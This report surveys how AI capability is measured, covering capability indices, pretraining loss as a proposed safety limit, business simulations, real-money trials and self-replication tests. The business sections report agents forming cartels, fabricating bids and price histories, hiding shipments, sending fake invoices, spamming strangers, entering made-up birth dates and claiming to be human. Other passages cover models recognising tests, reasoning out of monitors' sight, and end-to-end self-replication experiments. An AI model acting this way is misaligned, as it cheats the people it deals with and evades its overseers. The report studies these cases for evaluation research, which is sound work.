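Since the zero is arbitrary, a model with 150 points is not 50% more capable than one with 100. Gaps between models are more meaningful, but they depend on the assumption that all benchmarks follow the same S-curve. In the example, going from 50% to 73% on benchmark X and going from 88% to 95% are each worth one unit, but the scores don't prove that these are equal gains in ability. A different curve could fit the data about as well and would stretch some parts of the scale, so the order of the models is more reliable than the distances between them.

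METR's formula is nearly the same equation, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. A straight line on the ECI chart and an exponential curve on METR's can therefore describe the same progress. The main difference is that METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes people, while Epoch estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the models' own scores. Some forecasters convert ECI points into time horizons, but Naam thinks this greatly overestimates what AI can do in real research.

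Faults in the benchmarks also affect the index. For example, MMLU contains faulty questions, so even a perfect model would score only about 93%. The log-odds of 93% are 2.6, so MMLU results alone could never place a model more than 2.6/α units above the test's difficulty. Results from better benchmarks will partly correct such an error, but they can't correct a bias that most benchmarks share, such as a bias towards tasks that a machine can score.

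Even a clear change in the trend can be hard to interpret. The highest ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), looked at each company separately and found that only OpenAI's scores had begun to rise faster then. Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. On this reading, each company got one boost from using large-scale reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task) to train its models to reason, and Anthropic got it later. The data for single companies are sparse, but the industry-wide trend clearly depends on which company leads.

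### Anthropic's and METR's versions

Anthropic uses an internal adaptation of Epoch's method, known as AECI. According to the notes in *Epoch AI*, it covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. With it, the company can score models before release, using tests that outsiders have not seen.

However, few results connect the internal tests with the public ones. If two models had been tested only on benchmark X and two others only on benchmark Y, no calculation could put all four on one scale. If only one model had been tested on both, the whole comparison would depend on how typical that model was. AECI has more links than that, but too few for its scores to be comparable with Epoch's.

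METR used AECI in its review of Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The trend depends partly on which models are included. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with different selections of models and found that a jump with Claude Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fitted well.

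METR has its own index, MCI, and Kinniment and colleagues describe its statistical model in an appendix to their November 2026 update. With an index of this kind, METR can estimate a task's difficulty from the results of many models, without having to pay people to attempt the task. But without human times, a score no longer translates directly into an amount of human work, and that translation made the time horizon easy to understand.

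### Predicting text

Another way to escape saturation is to use what language models learn to do in the first stage of their training, called pretraining, which is to predict text. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how surprised the model is by the tokens that actually follow. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* gives the formula for a text of t tokens:

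perplexity = exp(−(1/t) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token, given the tokens before it. If a model gives the four tokens of a short phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, the average of −ln p is 1.15 and the perplexity is about 3.2. This means the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice between 3.2 equally likely options. Researchers usually report the average itself, 1.15, which they call log-perplexity, cross-entropy loss or simply loss. For both measures, lower values mean better predictions.

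Perplexity has to be measured on text that is new to the model, because perplexity on the training data can keep falling while the model merely memorises it, as Raschka notes. OpenAI uses its own private code. In an interview quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff called this code a very good test because they know it is not public, and joked that a model *is* its loss on the company's codebase.

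Small differences in loss add up over a long text. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 per token on this code, and a recent model had a loss of about 0.76. Over a thousand tokens, the difference adds up to about 230, so the newer model gives the actual code a probability about 10¹⁰⁰ times as high.

### OpenAI's case for a common limit

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed loss as a shared measure for AI companies. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, which he describes as training a compressor on a huge body of data. A good predictor is also a good compressor because it needs to store only what it failed to predict. He argues that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then draw out the intelligence gained in pretraining.

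Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* summarises Pachocki's evidence, a list of abilities that appeared as loss fell. GPT-3.5, with a loss of 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could usefully reason in writing before answering. Strong abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and at about 0.76 the models began to solve open mathematical problems in quick succession. Pachocki expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know what they will be.

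Pachocki therefore wants companies to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that none will cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a stated milestone. Loss would suit this purpose because a company can calculate it before the model has learned to act, it needs no new tasks each year, and it should work just as well when AI does most of the research. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit and no date.

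The list of abilities is weaker evidence than it seems. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that these models improve in every way over time, so a new ability that appears at 0.76 may owe as much to better reinforcement learning as to lower loss. He also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Setting a limit of 0.7 would therefore mean guessing which abilities appear beyond it.

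Pachocki himself names four weaknesses of loss as a measure, according to Mint's *Explained*. Loss is hard to compare between companies, doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and misses advances outside pretraining, such as reasoning in writing. Fourth, nobody knows the lowest possible loss. It can't be zero, because some of what programmers write is unpredictable. If the minimum were 0.6, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error. If it were close to zero, the same fall would remove about a tenth.

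Losses are hard to compare between companies largely because their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a file into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.9, and another splits it into 300 with an average loss of 0.75. Both totals are 225, so the models predict the file equally well, but the second appears far better. Dividing the total loss by the file's length in bytes would solve this. According to thezvi, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested this when he published a loss of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base. That figure is directly comparable with OpenAI's only because Microsoft uses the same tokens and OpenAI let it use the same private code.

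A lower loss doesn't even guarantee more correct predictions. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that perplexity can be an unsuitable basis for choosing between models. For example, suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 55% on each of ten yes-or-no questions. The answer it rates more likely is always correct, and its loss is 0.60. A second model gives the right answer 99% on nine of the questions and 1% on the other. It gets one question wrong but has a lower loss of 0.47. Such effects may matter less over millions of varied tokens, but a small difference in loss between two models could still come from confidence rather than knowledge.

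### The sudden fall in 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation, though AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation and argues that METR's analysis should have included it. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then quickly train larger models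 on computers it already had.

The earlier data fit gw's account well, since OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. If gw is right, the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and computing power, but it should continue if AI-assisted research is the main cause. There is less than a year of data after the bend, which is too little to tell which explanation is right.

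The factor of seven may also be too high. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. Tokens that cover more text are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would have made earlier progress look smaller than it was, though it would not explain the fall in 2026.

### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published his own company's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. As the basis for a limit, he thinks it has three drawbacks. The most important is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. Kaplan's comparison of loss with AECI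 appears in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report by a Chinese technology site:

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.9 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses, while their AECI scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

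Kaplan also expects companies to game the measure once a limit depends on it. They could stop pretraining just short of the limit and make up the difference later. He also worries that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach an agent to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. By contrast, Anthropic's larger pretrained models have looked better aligned. The company's automated rating of misaligned behaviour falls from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2, although Kaplan cautions that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

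He prefers to combine capability scores such as ECI, taken after all training, with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors based at AI companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor.

The table is a strong argument against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed using other measurements as well. Kaplan also concedes that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning internally, without writing it down where a monitor could read it. Loss could therefore be a useful warning that monitoring is about to get harder, even if it is a poor guide to what a finished model can do. An older alternative, limiting the computing power used in training, also has problems, since most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations. A METR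 employee who writes as Tenobrus considers loss a much better basis than computing power because much of the recent progress comes from using computers more efficiently.

### How the measures relate to autonomous action

Loss is the least informative measure of autonomy, and on its own it shows little of the change from chatbots to agents. OpenAI measures it on a base model, before the training that teaches a model to use tools and recover from mistakes. Between GPT-4 and o3, METR's time horizon rose from about 4 to 110 minutes, while loss fell only from about 0.91 to 0.902.

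ECI does better because it includes what models learn after pretraining. How much it reflects autonomous work depends on how many of its benchmarks involve agents, and a single score doesn't distinguish points gained by answering exam questions from points gained by finishing projects. Epoch AI gives Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 149.9, almost the same as GPT-5's 150, but METR's central estimate of its time horizon was one and a half times as long as GPT-5's. The confidence intervals overlap, so some of that gap may be due to chance.

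ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to testing autonomy directly. The player has to find out what to do, choose a goal and act on it without help. Most benchmarks state the task, which removes the first two steps. However, the games are short and predictable, they involve no one else, and a bad move only adds a few more moves. Astra's much lower score on AutomationBench's business tasks suggests that learning the rules of a closed game quickly is not enough for office work, where the relevant rules may be in someone's email.

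## Trials with money, businesses and paid work

Real work seldom comes with correct answers to grade against, so some researchers score agents on an economic result, such as the money in an agent's account at the end of a run or whether a client would pay for its work. The agent can use any method, and researchers don't have to agree on what counts as intelligence. But the result also depends on luck, prices and any help the agent got from people.

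### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents, released the best-known business simulation, Vending-Bench, in February 2025. The agent starts with $500 and one vending machine, and has to find wholesalers, order stock by email, set prices and pay $2 a day for the site. No single step is hard, but the agent has to keep acting sensibly for months of simulated time.

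In the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,218 in cash and stock. The only person who tried, playing once for five hours, finished with $844. But in some runs the agents broke down, often after a small misunderstanding, such as assuming that a delivery had arrived because the promised date had come. In one run, Claude decided that the business had closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. The breakdowns did not coincide with the agents' memory filling up, so more memory probably wouldn't have prevented them.

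Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a full year and scores only the final bank balance. Andon Labs added problems it had met while running real vending machines. Suppliers may quote absurd prices or go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and each average below comes from five or six runs.

| Model | Average balance after a year |
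|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | just under $5,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |

Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5 is probably real. Opus 5's lead of $245 over Opus 4.7 is too small to mean much, given the margin of error of $2,094. The best models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year and found good prices by haggling or switching suppliers. GPT-5.1 was too trusting. It paid one supplier that had gone out of business and bought cans of soda for $2.40 each, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

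Andon Labs fits a straight line to the successive record scores, which have risen by about $822 a month. Balances could not keep doubling, as in METR's exponential trend, however good the agents became, because one machine can sell only so many drinks. When it launched the second version, Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year, and Astra made a quarter of that. The estimate is a calculation, and no person has shown that that much can be earned.

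Researchers at Princeton built a harder simulation, CEO-Bench, in which an agent runs a software company for 500 days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent has to infer what customers want from cancellations and complaints. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports that most models went broke and that a simple set of rules with no AI beat nearly all of them. More tests should include a baseline like that, because a final balance alone doesn't show whether the agent's decisions improved the result.

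### Profit by dishonest means

In a multiplayer version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and it deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers. Opus 5 set its record while making up supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). The next batch of models did not collude, but Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 calculated fake price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

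Money gained by lying raises the bank balance as much as any other money, so the score partly measures how willing a model is to cheat its suppliers. A more honest model could rank lower without being any worse at business. The simulation probably also exaggerates the profit from dishonesty, because a real wholesaler cheated out of a shipment can stop supplying the customer or sue.

The agents may not have treated the suppliers as real. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on an Andon Labs post, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled details of the published paper, including that every product has a reference price and a base level of sales. Fable took a supplier's bankruptcy for a set-up and treated customers' complaints as exam questions. It also placed small orders that missed the wholesale discount, and it finished 12th. Some of its suspicions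 were correct, since the test's public description warns of bad suppliers and bankruptcies. Because Fable recognised the test, its ranking is poor evidence of how it would run a vending machine it believed was real.

### A real shop at Anthropic

In the first phase of *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. The shop lost money. Staff persuaded Claudius to sell tungsten cubes far below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

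The second phase, which Anthropic reported on that December, went much better. Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, took over the shop, which grew to include machines in New York and London. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, track its customers and collect payment before ordering. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

Anthropic thinks forcing Claudius to follow procedures was among the most useful changes. In the first phase, Claudius answered requests immediately with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Later it had to look up both first, so prices were higher and waits were longer, but both were realistic.

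A second agent, installed as chief executive, was much less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it tripled refunds, so the shop lost the same money in another way. It also approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had the same weaknesses. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

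It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better models, because Anthropic also changed the tools and instructions over the same period. The customers, who were employees, had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals.

Claudius still made mistakes that Vending-Bench cannot test. An engineer proposed locking in a price for onions to be delivered in January, and both agents were ready to agree until another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It also accepted an unsupported claim about a vote and announced that an employee had become chief executive.

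Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the system in their newsroom. Futurism reports that the shop started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. The reporters were trying to get free goods, so the trial was closer to a security test than to ordinary trading. Unlike the simulated suppliers, which were also adversarial but followed a script, the reporters could keep inventing new tricks until one worked.

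### Stores, spam and fifteen small businesses

Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco on 1 April 2026 and put an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, in charge of it. Luna got $100,000, a corporate credit card and two human employees. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) puts the rent at $7,500 a month for three years, so the budget would cover 13 months of rent if Luna spent it on nothing else.

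Luna posted job listings, interviewed applicants by phone and hired painters. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale. It also failed to schedule anyone to work, which closed the shop for three days. The store lost $13,000 in its first month, according to NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees*. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the lateness policy it had written. In September a visitor found no customers, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

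A Stockholm café run by another Andon Labs agent did better, at least for its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). But people may well visit an AI-run café once out of curiosity, and two weeks is too short to distinguish that from good management. A single café is also weak evidence of the agent's ability, since a bad location or high rent could make even a competent human owner fail.

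Online businesses are cheaper to start, so researchers can run several at once. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave each of seven models $300 and a computer, with instructions to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. None earned anything. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, so it began sending strangers invoices, totaling more than $12,000, for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and spammed them. Most of the agents were idle most of the time, and Muse was idle for more than 40 hours in a row.

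Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published on 5 December 2026, is the closest trial yet to Suleyman's million-dollar test. Three leading models each thought up and ran five businesses. Under the rules described in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business got $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and a browser. They also required the agents to deliver within 24 hours and barred them from contacting strangers to make sales, which ruled out the behaviour that Bottleneck Labs had seen.

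| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money. Astra ranked first without selling anything. It spent little on advertising and read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. An agent that did nothing would have lost no money and ranked above all of them, so the ranking is nearly worthless as a measure of business ability.

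Fable took in $698 and lost $1,013 across its five businesses, so it spent about $1,711. That is $156 per sale, while the average sale brought in $63. It turned 1.7% of advertising clicks into purchases, while businesses run by people typically manage about 4%. With only 11 sales, Fable's rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.9% to 3%, which is still below 4%. If Fable had matched the human rate on the same clicks, it would have taken in about $1,640 and almost broken even, ignoring any cost of filling the extra orders. That fits Andon Labs' view that these models can't yet run a profitable business but are getting close.

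### Luck, prices and hidden help

Fable and Neon could easily have ranked in the opposite order. One business, which printed funeral programmes, accounted for half of Fable's total loss. The two models' average losses differ by $54, and the standard error of that difference, calculated from the losses of the ten businesses, is about $83. Running more businesses would reduce the standard error, but another trial next summer would have different advertising prices and no Christmas shoppers, whereas a simulation can test next year's models in exactly the same market.

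Researchers can sometimes repeat a trial in a real market by running copies of the market, though they can't run several copies of a physical shop like Luna's in the same location. Anthropic had Claude agents trade employees' belongings in four simultaneous versions of a marketplace, one of which determined who actually got what. In two of the versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, so differences between those two runs give some idea of how much chance affects the results.

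Human help is harder to standardise. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that the company charged its vending agents a fee when they asked it to order or restock, so this help appears in the accounts. A colleague's warning that a contract is illegal is harder to price. Claudius also could not pay for anything itself, so a person saw every purchase. Make Me a Million-Bench allowed no human help, but Astra still filed 21 requests for it. An agent can look more autonomous because it is less honest. Neon needed less help but twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do.

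Models rank differently at selling in the simulation and in the real trials. Fable came 12th in Vending-Bench 2 but made 11 of the 12 real sales. GPT-6 Astra leads the simulation, but its successor sold nothing in the trials with real money. A model does well in the simulation by staying organised for a year, with customers already walking past its machine. In the real trials the agents had to find customers, which no model did well.

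### Work that experts or clients would accept

Paid assignments avoid some of these problems because the AI doesn't have to find a customer. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied 1,320 tasks from their own work, such as a legal brief, an engineering design or a nursing care plan. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. Other experts from the same occupation compare the AI's work with the professional's without knowing which is which.

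In the first results, the experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, and GPT-5's in 38.8%. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro had raised the top score to 74.1%.

The Remote Labor Index, released by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI a month after GDPval, had almost the opposite results. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animation, architecture, game development and audio production. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent was initially Manus, which succeeded on six projects (2.5%). Claude Opus 4.5 later succeeded on nine (3.75%).

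The freelance projects took longer, about 29 hours on average, though half took less than 12. But length alone can't explain the gap. If success fell with task length as gradually as it does on METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.5, going from seven hours to 29 would lower the success rate from 47.6% to only about 28%.

The kind of work probably matters more. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, which language models can produce by writing text or code. Many freelance projects end in a video, a 3D model or a set of drawings, and the agent has to see its work to notice errors such as a chair floating above the floor or a house changing shape between two views. METR's much shorter horizons for work on a computer screen suggest the same weakness.

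A client also accepts or rejects a whole project. If a job has ten parts and the agent gets each one right 70% of the time, it will get all ten right in only about 3% of attempts. An agent could therefore do most of the work well and still score close to zero. GDPval's tasks are more self-contained and come with complete instructions and the necessary files.

So in 2025 an AI could often match a professional on a well-specified office document, but could hardly ever deliver a complete multimedia project. Neither percentage measures the share of jobs that AI could take over, because GDPval leaves out the meetings in which people work out what the task is, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out most office work. Both also give the agent a fixed brief, whereas a freelancer can send a draft and ask what to change. Many of the rejected projects might have been accepted after that kind of feedback.

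### What the work costs

An economic test should also count the cost of running the agent, but many don't. Make Me a Million-Bench leaves computing costs out of its losses. Bottleneck Labs counted them and found that its agents used about $2,800 of computing while spending $360 on their businesses.

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, calculated that when leading models succeed at METR tasks as long as their 50% horizon, the length at which they succeed half the time, they cost about 3% as much as a human. Including failed runs, assuming they cost the same as successful ones, would double this to about 6%, excluding the cost of checking the work.

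Comparing costs is harder when the work has no natural end. For example, people and agents can keep spending money on making a program faster, because a little more speed is nearly always possible. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a measure for such work called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which spending on a person or an agent produces the same improvement. Agents typically make quick progress and then stall, while people improve things more steadily, so an agent achieves more for the same money below that budget and a person achieves more above it.

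METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two.

To price the human work, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contestants and had a language model estimate the hours spent on each record. After METR corrected the estimates against the interviews, they came to about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

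METR then started six models from the record training time of 85.56 seconds, set in March 2026, and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR re-ran their programs, so their horizons are zero. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, at $3,300. At a human cost of $2,500 for each 1% gain, this means it had made training about 1.3% faster by that point (a little over one second). By the end of its run the gain was about 1.5%, which would have cost about $3,750 from a person.

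The horizon depends heavily on the price of human work, which is the least certain number in the calculation. METR repeated it with a lower and a higher price:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the price of human work changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120, and at the lowest price GPT-5.5 has a longer horizon. The true price is probably higher than $2,500. METR left out another 500 hours that one contestant estimated he had spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over his 18 records, that time adds 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours the contestants reported for an average record.

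Other choices work against the agents. They always had 32 processors available, and experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. The people had mostly used a single processor and told METR that they were short of ideas, not computing power. METR expects that a better scaffold would cut the agents' costs but would hardly change the horizon or the largest gain they could reach.

The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes accounting for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. At human prices, the acceptable part of Opus 4.8's final result was worth about $2,250. Some of the remaining speedup came from tuning the program so closely to the contest's exact target that it would be useless elsewhere. The maintainer called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs", though he admired GPT-5.5's faster method of loading data.

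Once an agent has been run to its horizon, running it again won't give the same value for money. METR compares the work to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those quickly and has nothing left to pick on a second run. Human contestants keep finding further improvements, and their cost per 1% improvement stayed surprisingly stable while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. METR values all the human work on the speedrun at about $250,000.

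These figures cover agents working alone, and a person using an agent may do better than either alone. They also come from one contest, which the models' developers may have trained on. The Decoder points out that the newest generation of models could change the results. If an agent's progress no longer slows down faster than a person's, the two curves will not cross. The agent will then be the better buy at any budget and will have no expenditure horizon.

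## Thresholds for self-replication and automated AI research

AI developers set thresholds for certain dangerous abilities in their safety policies. Under these policies, a model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards or further testing. Tests for these abilities have to measure the most an agent could do, whereas trials with money measure how well it usually does.

Some thresholds concern help with biological weapons or hacking, and two others concern autonomy. One is for AI that can keep itself running and spread to new computers, and the other is for AI that can do the work of AI researchers. Neither ability requires AGI. An agent could pay for its own servers with routine freelance work and still fail at most office jobs. An agent that could only write and test code might still speed up the development of more capable AI.

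### Autonomous replication and adaptation

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, call the first ability autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). An AI system has it to the extent that it can do four things by itself:

- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime
- use money or other resources to get more computing power
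- install its scaffold and its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on new systems, and improve itself
- recognise when a strategy is failing and try another

The definition doesn't require the AI to break out of its developer's computers, because Kinniment and colleagues wanted a threshold that would still be useful if someone leaked or stole the weights.

They chose ARA partly because it limits what testers can conclude from any other test. Studying one copy of a model for a week shows testers what one copy can do in that time. If copies could pay for themselves, testers would have to consider what millions of them might do over several years. Even simple crimes such as blackmail could do serious damage at that scale.

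### The first test, in 2023

The researchers worked at the organisation now called METR. They built three agents from versions of GPT-4 and one from Anthropic's Claude 1.3, and gave each the same 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password on a computer, and one of the hardest was to retrain a small language model to handle longer texts. They wanted to measure ability, not willingness, so when a model refused a task, they edited its reply into a promise to make a plan.

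The agents succeeded in nine of 48 attempts, and eight of the tasks were not completed by any agent. They could often propose a sensible plan and carry out single steps, but got stuck when something went wrong. One agent that had to find a company's new employees invented names and email addresses instead.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately chose tasks easier than ARA. They were fairly confident that an agent capable of ARA in messy real conditions would solve most or all of them, so the failures were good evidence that these agents were far from ARA. They did not extend this conclusion to the next generation of agents, because a better scaffold, a larger model or more training could change the result. The released version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than an earlier version, although OpenAI's extra training had aimed only to make it more helpful and less harmful.

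### RepliBench

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, introduced RepliBench, a set of 20 tests of the skills needed for self-replication. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, tracks 11 of them over time. They cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping the copy running. RepliBench's tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require.

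The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and had more trouble copying a model onto new machines and keeping it there. The AI Security Institute thinks these models would be unlikely to replicate themselves under real conditions, and has seen no evidence of a model trying to do so spontaneously.

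### What the parts show about the whole

An agent that averages 60% across the stages of a process can have a much lower chance of completing the whole process. If each of four stages had a 60% chance of success, independent of the others, the agent would complete all four about 13% of the time. If the success rates were instead 90%, 90%, 50% and 10%, the average would be the same, but the agent would complete all four only about 4% of the time.

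Multiplying the success rates of each stage can also underestimate an agent that is able to retry. If a stage works 10% of the time and the agent can try it 20 times, it has an 88% chance of at least one success. This figure assumes that the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures.

Tests of individual steps are better at ruling out the full capability than at confirming it. An agent that can never complete a necessary step cannot complete the process, but testers may be wrong about which steps are necessary. For example, an agent would not need to pass an identity check if a human accomplice rented servers for it.

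*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) points out that METR's 12 tasks tested the key abilities separately, not end to end. In 2026, the security lab Palisade Research ran an end-to-end test of the copying stage. Agents had to gain access to another computer on a test network, install a model there and start it. The success rate of leading models rose from 6% to 81% in a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*.

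This suggests rapid progress at one of the stages where AISI had found models weak, but the conditions were much easier than real ones. Palisade told the agents which computers to attack, and those computers had weak defences. Models such as GPT and Claude cannot access their own weights, so they installed a different, openly available model. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares the test environments to "soft jelly" and says that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new copy would be very noticeable.

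Palisade's agents also didn't have to earn money. When Andon Labs gave leading models real businesses to run in late 2026, all 15 businesses lost money. The definition of ARA allows for freelance work and crime, which that trial did not test, so the losses don't rule out that models have the first of the four abilities.

### Replication in company policies

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from September 2023, made ARA an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company changed it to a checkpoint, which would only prompt more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic said it had wanted a threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and no longer thought the abilities it had first considered needed the stricter safeguards. The July 2026 version has no separate threshold for replication.

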